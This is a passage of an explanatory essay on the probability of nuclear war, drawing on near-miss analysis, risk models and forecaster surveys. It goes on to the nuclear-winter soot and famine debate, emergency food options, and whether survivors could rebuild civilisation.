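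A longer list of near-misses does not necessarily mean a higher risk, since it will usually include weaker cases. One serious case can also account for more of the risk than all the others together. If the Cuban missile crisis had a 30 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war and the other 12 cases had 0.1 per cent each, the combined chance would be about 31 per cent, nearly all of it from Cuba.

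### Do survivors see a biased record?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate how often catastrophes that kill everyone occur, because nobody survives to study the histories in which they happened. This is an observer selection effect. Similarly, a fishing net with six-inch holes catches only long fish, so its catch provides no evidence about how many short ones are in the pond. The paper was about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but the same bias could affect what people infer from 81 years without nuclear war.

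In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 possible histories of one period, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption that humans survive. Humans are therefore alive at the end of 55 histories, and only 5 of those, or 9 per cent, include an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

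Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it leaves out a piece of evidence, the survivors' own survival, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare. Suppose the survivors find one eruption in eleven periods and want to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, the frequency they observed. Among histories with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 1 in 2. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

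Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth and would survive even if everyone on Earth died. The Martian would treat a record without catastrophe as ordinary evidence that the risk is low, and a person on Earth with the same information has no good reason to disagree. This is persuasive, though Thomas expects some philosophers to object to one step because they think the total number of people in a possible world affects how likely someone is to be living in it.

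The dispute hardly matters for most nuclear wars, because they would leave survivors who knew about them. Suppose the risk of war is 1 per cent a year, and 1 war in 100 would leave nobody alive. Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, survivors would see a rate of 0.99 per cent a year. Secrecy about near-misses probably causes much more bias.

### Models of how a war could start

A model breaks the path to war into steps that may be easier to estimate than the whole. In 2008 the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman published such a model, limited to crises involving Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news report on his work, lists three events that he thought could have started such a crisis: the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Three events in about fifty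 years is a rate of 6 per cent a year. Hellman gave each event a 33 per cent chance of leading to a major crisis, and each major crisis a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use. Together these give a 0.2 to 1 per cent chance of nuclear use a year. He gave nuclear use a 10 to 50 per cent chance of growing into a full-scale war, so the chance of full-scale war is 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year.

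Hellman compared this risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, since a modern plant has less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure each year. He called the range a lower bound because it covered only one route to war. It is a lower bound only if the inputs are sound, and the model relies heavily on the crisis of 1962, the only major crisis to follow from the three events. In a later chapter, Hellman acknowledged that risk analysis suits a cooling pump, which either works or fails, better than a crisis, which can be more or less dangerous. He argued that an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can still be useful, which seems right when people's intuitions differ by more than that.

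*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different route to nuclear war in much more detail, in which the US or Russia launches in response to a false warning. In the model, false alarms occur at random, at rates taken from American records for 1977 to 1983. Officers either dismiss an alarm or refer it to the national leaders, who may then launch. The model also includes US-Russian crises, which last 13 to 30 days and have a most likely rate of one every fifty years. Because most of the inputs are very uncertain, the researchers ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the value of each input from a range.

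| When a false alarm could cause a launch | Average yearly risk | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Only during a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a minority of runs produced very high risks. Some of those risks, such as 7 per cent a year, are hard to believe because they are well above the upper bound from the historical record. Even at 2 per cent a year, an accidental war between 1975 and 2012 would have been about as likely as not.

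The figures may be high partly because of how the model treats steps that have never failed. It uses the same reasoning as Laplace's rule, so the average estimate is 1 in 4 after two trials without a failure and 1 in 52 after fifty. Fewer serious alarms therefore raise the estimated chance that officers would refer the next one to the president, which partly cancels the benefit. The researchers also assumed that Soviet and Russian procedures worked much like American ones. Podvig's evidence that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions suggests that this assumption overstates the risk from Moscow.

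Barrett and colleagues put less weight on particular values than on ranges and trends. The model is probably more useful for comparing policies. For example, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year.

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every way a nuclear war could begin, using a model with 14 scenarios. In one main group, a state knowingly strikes first, perhaps during a conventional war, and in the other it strikes because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. They decline to estimate the total probability because doing so would need considerable guesswork and the result would probably be quite wrong. A total added up from the scenarios could be no better than the estimates for each one. Scouras, reflecting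 on a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, concludes that case studies, expert judgement, risk models and complex systems theory are each insufficient alone.

### Asking experts and forecasters

Experts can at least consider factors that are hard to model. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear policy experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

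| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public (401 people) | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

Participants with higher estimates pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with lower estimates stressed the long record of non-use and leaders' interest in avoiding catastrophe. Some also thought that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange targeting major cities, which they considered unlikely.

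Participants also said how particular events would change their forecasts. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill 500 people by 2030. Such fighting would have tripled the median expert's forecast of a nuclear catastrophe. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan seemed more likely, at 25 per cent, and would have roughly doubled the forecast. An accidental nuclear explosion would not have changed the median forecast. About 15 per cent of participants would have lowered theirs, because such an accident might shock governments into reducing the risk.

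The experts' answers about particular kinds of attack fit the 5 per cent figure poorly. The median expert gave a 1 per cent chance of a deliberate nuclear attack before 2030, and such an attack would have raised the forecast of a catastrophe to 20 per cent. The median chance of an attack launched in the mistaken belief that one was already under way was 1.3 per cent, and that would have raised the forecast to 15 per cent. Together, the two kinds of attack contribute only about 0.4 percentage points to the risk. Nearly all of the 5 per cent must therefore come from attacks that begin in the following fifteen years, when the yearly risk would have to be more than four times as high as before 2030. Medians from different questions do not combine exactly, but the experts either expected the danger to grow or gave a higher probability of catastrophe than their answers about particular attacks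 imply.

It is unclear which group to trust. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, and nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars. The experts know more about the subject, but their estimates may be too high, because people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to work on it or to spend hours on a survey about it. There is a modest case for leaning towards the superforecasters, but the 0.05 per cent figure is not well established.

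Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) shows more clearly how deep the disagreement is. In three workshops in 2024, 36 experts and forecasters considered crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. They estimated the chance of moving from each level of violence to the next, up to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, the chance of all-out nuclear war implied by their estimates ranged from about 1 in 11 to roughly 1 in a billion trillion, a difference of twenty orders of magnitude.

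Part of the difference between estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. Giving each of five steps a 10 per cent chance produces an estimate of 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1 per cent produces 1 in 10 billion. Participants also disagreed about which steps would lead to all-out war. On average, each participant attributed 70 to 75 per cent of the risk to a single sequence, but between them they chose five to eight different sequences for each crisis. In this study, unlike the larger survey, participants' estimates were unrelated to their type of expertise.

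Forecasts for a real war also varied widely. In March 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

That same month the forecasting platform Metaculus asked 13 of its most successful forecasters about the rest of 2022. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports their median estimate of 0.35 per cent for a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with each side launching at least 100 warheads. The forecasters thought a mistake or false alarm was the most likely cause. They gave a 2 per cent chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill someone outside Russia, and at most a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion in Ukraine. Most of the questions did not allow answers below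 1 per cent.

Six months later Russia was losing ground, and American intelligence put the chance of nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if the Russian front collapsed. The March forecasts may still have been reasonable, since nobody knew in March how the war would go. None of the events happened in 2022, but that is a very weak test of the forecasts, because an event with a 10 per cent chance most likely won't happen, and neither will one with a 0.01 per cent chance.

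### How older forecasts have fared

Some earlier forecasts can be checked against more years of events. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 11 specialists in nuclear weapons and 23 other people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked the answers in 2022, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Williams and colleagues describe three other surveys. In the table below, the 1997 figures are averages and the others are medians.

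| Year | Who answered | Event | Forecast | Yearly risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 specialists | Use in combat within 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | Did not happen |
| 1997 | 23 others | Use in combat within 25 years | 18% | 0.8% | Did not happen |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | Did not happen |
| 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2–0.3% | Open |
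| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by a tenth by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% | Open |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by a tenth by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% | Open |

Williams and colleagues give both figures for the 2015 survey. The high forecast from 2005 partly reflects fear of terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Barrett and colleagues report that 79 per cent of respondents expected any nuclear attack to come from terrorists. Even that forecast has not clearly failed, because a risk of 2.2 per cent a year continuing until 2026 would still have left a 63 per cent chance of no attack.

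The specialists of 1997 scored better than the other participants because they had given lower probabilities of nuclear war. Tetlock used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the specialists averaged 0.01 while the others averaged 0.06. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists 0.85 and the others 0.73. The answer sheet offered only steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the risk was 3 per cent had to choose between 0 and 10.

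Both groups gave about a 30 per cent chance of nuclear use by 2047. The specialists' forecasts implied that, if the first 25 years passed without nuclear use, the risk from 2022 to 2047 would be about 20 per cent, nearly twice their forecast for the first 25 years. The specialists have scored better so far, but this does not help to test their 30 per cent forecast, because the other group's was almost the same.

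Forecasters also seem to pay too little attention to the size of the war. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a yearly risk of 0.06 per cent for a war that would kill roughly 800 million people. Two years later a panel of 41 gave 0.05 per cent for one that killed 10 million. The second estimate should be higher, since any war that killed 800 million people over a few years would also count as one that killed 10 million. The panels were different, but that probably does not explain the whole discrepancy.

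Most of these estimates put the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least tens of millions of people at between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent a year, or between 5 and 39 per cent over a century. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who made the estimates all knew the same short history and probably many of the same arguments.

### Whether the risk is rising

The surveys cannot establish whether the risk of nuclear war has changed over time. The yearly estimates fall from 2005 onwards, but this is probably because the later surveys covered much larger wars. No survey repeated an earlier survey's question with a comparable panel.

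In February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, 34 per cent of Americans polled thought a nuclear war was very or fairly likely within ten years. When Americans were asked the same question two years later, 67 per cent did. Many more people had evidently become worried, but the polls did not measure how probable they thought a war was. The two results also come from different polling sources, YouGov and Statista, so differences in method may explain some of the increase.

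The experts surveyed in 2024 would probably give higher estimates now, though this is a guess until someone asks them again. Those who gave high figures then were worried about fighting between nuclear powers and the loss of arms control. Since then, India and Pakistan have exchanged missile strikes, and New START has expired.

People often cite the Doomsday Clock as a measure of rising risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and research organisation, moved it from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight on 27 January 2026. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives qualitative reasons for the nuclear part of the decision, citing the growth of arsenals, an almost complete lack of talks on strategic stability between nuclear adversaries, and three conflicts that carried a risk of nuclear escalation.

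The Doomsday Clock is a warning, and nobody can convert it into a probability of nuclear war, because the board that sets it publishes no formula for turning dangers into seconds and also considers climate change and new technologies. A move of four seconds therefore does not mean that nuclear war has become 4 or 5 per cent more likely. The clock also changes too slowly to follow a crisis. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, almost five times as far from midnight as it is now.

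## What a nuclear war would do to climate and food

In the gravest estimates of a nuclear war's effects, most deaths occur in countries that no weapon has hit. People there starve because smoke from burning cities has dimmed the sun and ruined harvests. Scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about how likely such a famine is, but it would turn a war between a few states into a global catastrophe.

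### Direct deaths

A nuclear explosion gives off intense heat, which burns people and starts fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows knocks down buildings and can blow out some fires while starting others. An explosion close to the ground also draws pulverised soil and rubble into the cloud. The heavier particles come down within a day as highly radioactive fallout, and finer ones spread around the world. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 150,000 and 246,000 people, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025).

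Attacks on missile silos would probably produce the worst fallout, and attacks on cities the worst smoke. To destroy silos, an attacker would explode warheads at or near the ground, which produces the most fallout, but silos are mostly in open country with little to burn. Warheads exploded higher up do more damage to a city and start more fires.

### From warheads to soot

Smoke matters for the climate only if it rises high enough. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 12 kilometres up at middle latitudes, is above the weather, so soot can stay there for years. It also absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which lifts it higher still. The amount that gets there is a product of five numbers:

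soot in the stratosphere = number of weapons × area each one burns × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that turns to soot × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere

Suppose 100 weapons of the size used on Hiroshima each burn a circle two kilometres in radius, about 1,260 square kilometres in all. If dense city districts contain 25 grams of burnable material per square centimetre, the fires consume about 314 million tonnes. If 2 per cent of that becomes soot and 80 per cent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the stratosphere receives 5 million tonnes, a standard figure for a small war between India and Pakistan. With one gram of fuel per square centimetre, the same calculation gives only 0.2 million tonnes, and the total would be lower still because weaker fires don't lift their smoke as high.

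Small disagreements about each number therefore add up. A 1990 estimate of the soot from an all-out war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact ranged from 20 to 290 million tonnes, according to *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025).

### From soot to famine

The leading estimate of deaths comes from a 2022 *Nature Food* study by Lili Xia and colleagues. They put the soot from several imagined wars into a climate model, used the resulting weather to run models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed.

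| War | Weapons, all on urban targets | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
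| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US–Russian | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column depends heavily on assumptions about how people would respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops completely, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people. In their model, each country gives as many of its people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest get nothing. Farmers do not switch crops or run short of fuel or fertiliser. The population is that of 2010, when the countries studied had 6.7 billion people.

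In the regional war with 250 weapons of 50 kilotons, India and Pakistan would use about 70 per cent of their roughly 360 warheads, all against cities. The soot would cut crop production by more than half in much of the northern middle and high latitudes. In the second year China would have 60 per cent less food than in 2010, Russia 81 per cent less and the United States 33 per cent less. Ignoring the damage done by the bombs, India and Pakistan would have slightly more food, because they are further south and would keep what they normally export.

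The world's food supply would fall by only 17 per cent in this case. That leaves an average of about 2,360 kilocalories per person a day, enough to keep everyone alive if people shared it equally and wasted very little. The estimate of 1.4 billion people without food comes mainly from the assumption that countries with food would not send it to countries without.

The US–Russian war also includes attacks on China, Japan, France, Germany and Britain. Average temperatures in farming regions would fall by almost 15°C within two years. The world as a whole would cool by nearly 10°C, and rainfall would drop by about 58 per cent, according to Eos, an earth science magazine. Crop production would fall by around 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. The food left in the second year would average about 650 kilocalories per person a day, far too little to live on. Shared equally among survivors,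 it could keep only about a third of the population alive. Even without trade, though, more than a billion people would have enough to eat.

The number of weapons is open to question in both wars. The case with 2.5 billion people at risk assumes 500 weapons, more than India and Pakistan have combined. The US–Russian case assumes 4,400, more than the two countries have deployed but within their stockpiles. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies committee proposed that future modelling use 2,000 warheads for a war between major powers and 150 for a regional one. The committee thought states were more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them, and it wanted a realistic mix of urban and other targets. If soot decreased in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes. The real figure might be higher,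 since the first weapons would probably hit the densest cities, or much lower if many were aimed at missile silos.

### Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

The main challenge to predictions of nuclear winter comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) studied the war with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons, simulating the explosion, fire and smoke in detail instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), they found that about 4 million tonnes of carbon would enter the air but would not stay there. Most of it would remain low enough for rain to remove.

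The two sides largely agree about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere. When the Los Alamos team put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere in their climate model, just below the stratosphere, the result was cooling similar to earlier estimates. Hess's *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), an outside review, likewise traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

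Alan Robock, Owen Toon and colleagues, who had produced many of the higher estimates, objected that Los Alamos had simulated the wrong fire. It had used the East Lake area of Atlanta, which includes a country club, to represent Indian and Pakistani cities. In the Second World War, firestorms (fires so intense that they draw in air from all sides) tended to form where there were more than 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre and the wind was slower than about 3.6 metres per second. The Los Alamos team answered the main criticisms in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019):

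| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| There was too little fuel | Further simulations covered a range of fuel loads |
| The wind was too strong | The wind at the surface was 2.4 metres per second, below the firestorm threshold |
| The model left out heat released when clouds form, which lifts smoke higher | This needs more research |
| The simulation was too short | It covered the period when most of the soot that could rise high enough is emitted |

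The Los Alamos team accepted that its original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete. Robock answers that the contents of concrete buildings burn. Neither side had a good inventory of what those cities contain. The Los Alamos team also pointed out that its simulation counted all the burned fuel as soot, which greatly overstates the amount of soot. However, this does not compensate for a weak fire, because rain can remove the extra soot before it rises out of the lower atmosphere.

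Later work suggests that the missing heat from cloud formation matters. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) simulated 90 minutes of burning in different weather. For a fire two kilometres in radius, 31 per cent of the smoke rose above 9 kilometres in humid air, compared with 9 per cent in dry air with the same wind. In dry air with wind three times as fast, 0.01 per cent did. Even in the humid case, 7 per cent had reached the stratosphere by the end, though sunlight might have lifted more of it later. Toon was one of the researchers, so this is not independent support. The simulated fires also burned logging debris with 1.3 grams of fuel per square centimetre, much less than a dense city would have, and the model did not include smoke heating the air or forming cloud droplets.

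A study from another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, partly supports each side. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) found that the cooling depends on the fuel for the fires. Fires in dense urban areas could cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while suburban fires would have little or no effect, according to ZME Science. Toon's group had estimated a similar 1.25°C of cooling for the same number and size of weapons. But Wagman and colleagues found that the climate effect would last about four years, not the 8 to 15 years of earlier studies.

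Studies also disagree about how long soot would stay up. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills and colleagues (2014) calculated that the amount in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its starting level. Cheung and colleagues, using a separately developed Canadian model, found about three and a half years for the soot that rose highest. More than two-thirds of the soot in their simulations stayed below about 15 kilometres, and most of that was gone within a year. They also found that a winter war with 12 million tonnes of soot would briefly warm the Earth's surface in the first summer, before the long cooling. Their model represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable above about 40 million tonnes of soot, so it cannot test the worst case.

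If soot left the atmosphere faster, this would do more to shorten a famine than to prevent one. After a year and a half, about 84 per cent of the soot would remain at the slower rate and 65 per cent at the faster one. After five years, about 56 and 24 per cent would remain.

In 2019 Australian bushfires put about 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, though only 2.5 per cent of it was soot. This shows that large fires can inject smoke that high and that sunlight can then lift it further, but not how much would rise from a modern city after a nuclear explosion. The Los Alamos result is probably a reasonable guide to suburbs, but a poor one to crowded districts full of fuel. A figure such as 80 per cent of soot reaching the stratosphere is also hard to defend for every target in all weather.

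### The official reviews

The US Congress commissioned the National Academies to examine the dispute. Their committee did no modelling of its own and, as Congress had specified, left out fallout. It found the most uncertainty in what would burn and what the fires would emit, and in how societies would respond. It recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. At the launch, speakers urged researchers to study the "realm of possible outcomes" more and extreme cases less, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

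Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the committee largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. He argues that scientists' positions tend to follow their employers' interests. Weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that might involve striking first, and nuclear winter would make a first strike self-defeating because the smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests. This possible bias is a good reason to want outside checks, especially as other researchers cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code. But it does not establish which studies are right, and Wagman's results show that a weapons laboratory can also find substantial cooling.

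The university research needs checking as well. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, points out that a small number of researchers produced most of it and that many studies reuse the same climate simulations. Studies that share a simulation do not independently confirm its results. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot.

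A United Nations panel is reviewing the effects of nuclear war, including fallout. The General Assembly created it in December 2024, and its 21 members are due to report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The previous UN study of this kind dates from 1988. The panel met in Geneva in September 2026, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described its work as continuing in November.

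Its members include Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, so the sceptical side is represented. One of its deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. At the panel's first meeting, he told reporters that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Nation (Thailand), *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025), though none of the famine estimates above is that high.

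### Feeding people without normal harvests

Governments could do a good deal to reduce a famine. They could ration food from the start, since the world stores only about nine months' supply. They could also slaughter livestock and give people the grain the animals would have eaten. Farmers could plant hardier crops or move crops towards the tropics.

New Zealand is one of the countries best placed to feed itself in a nuclear winter. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* estimates that wheat and carrots grown on 38 per cent of its present cropland could meet its people's basic needs, even in the most severe nuclear winter. But its current frost-resistant crops would supply only 29 per cent of the energy its people need in such a winter, so farmers would have to find seed and switch crops quickly. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks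 disrupting trade*, a case study of one medium-sized city, finds that about 344 square metres of urban land planted with sugar beet and spinach could feed one person. That figure assumes ordinary yields, so more land would probably be needed in a dark, cold summer.

In the worst case, most countries would need food that hardly depends on sunlight or warm fields. Candidates include seaweed, sugar made from wood or straw, and protein from microbes grown in tanks. Pham and colleagues conclude in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) that such foods could provide adequate diets if producers expanded output fast enough. Jehn cites a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths.

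This finding is about what is technically possible. Jehn wrote with help from ALLFED, an organisation that promotes these foods, but is frank about the obstacles. Nobody has tested how crops grow in the light expected during a nuclear winter, and the first growth-chamber trials are still under way. Factories would have to start producing within months, possibly without electricity or parts from bombed countries. Losing fertiliser and pesticides could cut farm output by up to 70 per cent, and some of that loss would be on top of the losses from cold.

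Trade may be the hardest part to predict. When rice prices rose in 2007–08, exporting countries restricted sales to protect their own people, which pushed prices higher and led others to do the same. The shortage after a nuclear war would be far greater, and governments would have to decide whether to export food while unsure of their own next harvest. Assuming that trade continues smoothly is at least as doubtful as assuming that it all stops, which may be too pessimistic.

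### Which step matters most

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the most uncertain part of the estimate, because figures for the same war can range from almost none to millions of tonnes. The table shows roughly how the number of people without food would change if one of Xia and colleagues' assumptions changed and the others stayed the same. Soot in the stratosphere spreads around the world whoever fought the war, so their smaller cases can also represent a larger war that sent less soot there than they assumed.

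| Changed assumption | India–Pakistan, 250 weapons of 50 kilotons | US–Russian war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Much less soot reaches the stratosphere | 255 million at 5 million tonnes | 2.5 billion at 47 million tonnes |
| Almost no soot reaches the stratosphere | Close to zero from cooling | Close to zero from cooling |
| Households waste no food | Some reduction | 5.1 billion |
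| The world shares food equally | Close to zero, if people waste very little | Still more than 4 billion |
| Trade continues and emergency foods expand quickly | Potentially close to zero | Potentially close to zero |

The Los Alamos result covered a war with 100 small weapons, and the third row extends it well beyond that. Larger weapons start larger fires, and Reisner himself told Eos that the effect of a nuclear war on the climate was unresolved. Even without cooling, the war would still kill people directly, and others could starve because it had destroyed ports, fuel supplies and fertiliser plants.

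After a regional war, whether governments kept trading food could matter as much as the physics of smoke. After a US–Russian war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot, most people would not have enough to eat even if trade continued, and their survival would depend on foods that nobody has yet produced at close to the necessary scale.

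## Whether nuclear war could end civilisation for good

Even in the worst famine estimate for a US–Russian war, more than a billion people would have enough to eat. Such a war would be the deadliest event in history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors later died out or never rebuilt. There are fairly good reasons to expect some people to survive, but researchers know much less about whether they would rebuild.

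### Why extinction might be worse than the deaths alone

Extinction leaves nobody alive, or too few people for the species to survive. In a permanent collapse, people survive but never regain an industrial civilisation. In a severe setback, they regain it, though this could take centuries. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a popular video, notes that the city of Rome did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after its decline.

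In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Parfit, he expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater.

Most people would be right if only deaths mattered. With 8.2 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion, and the second would kill everyone, or 82 million more. But the second war would also prevent all future generations from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate is that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, more than a million for each person alive today. On this view, a permanent collapse is also far worse than the deaths it involves, because it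 would destroy most of that potential future. A temporary setback would destroy much less of it. If civilisation could last a million years, a thousand-year delay would take up 0.1 per cent of that time.

McMahan (1986) applied similar reasoning to nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, people debated whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning whether Soviet domination would be worse than nuclear war. McMahan objected that this debate left out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, future generations.

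Some philosophers deny that people who never exist can lose anything. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) discusses a third child whom the author could have had but did not. Many people feel that this child was not a victim, however happy its life would have been. If they are right, the people who never exist because of an extinction are not victims either, and the main harm is to those who die. But most parents would think it wrong to have a child who would only suffer, so the interests of possible people seem to matter in at least that case. Antinatalists, as Roberts describes them, hold that extinction would be the better outcome even if future people would be happy and harm nobody.

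The public mostly does not share Parfit's view, though more people do when prompted to think about the future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a version in which the smaller catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23 per cent thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was the worse one. This rose to 50 per cent when participants were reminded of the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were told the future would be far better than the present. Many people had apparently not considered the future until prompted. But the last version also assumed that the future would be very good, which is itself in dispute.

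### Why some people would probably survive

No arsenal has ever been large enough to kill everyone with explosions alone. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours calculates in *Nuclear weapons* that an 800-kiloton warhead would kill nearly everyone within about 20 square kilometres. Destroying all the world's urban land would take about 175,000 such warheads, fourteen times the world's total stockpile, and would still miss the 45 per cent of people who live outside cities.

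Fallout would also miss large areas. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, cites a 1983 estimate that a war with 10,000 megatons of explosive power would spread lethal fallout over about 30 per cent of the northern hemisphere. US and Russian weapons now total roughly 2,500 megatons, which would cover about 7.5 per cent if the area shrank in proportion. Billions of people could still live in the affected area. Abandoned nuclear power stations might also melt down, but Australia, for example, has only one reactor.

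People in the southern hemisphere would probably have the best chance of feeding themselves. In the severe nuclear winters that Rodriguez considers, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the north but by 5 to 10°C in the south. Farming could continue in parts of New Zealand and Australia, and possibly in South America and central Africa.

Rodriguez considers a war that kills 90 per cent of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. About 800 million people survive the war, but she expects hundreds of millions of them to die in the famine and fighting that follow. The rest could live on stored food and supplies for between one year and a decade or more while they learned to farm or fish in the new conditions. Between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, so many survivors would already have some of the skills. Others could learn from books. European explorers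 without local knowledge once starved in places where local people lived well, but Rodriguez found almost all of that knowledge in a bestselling survival guide.

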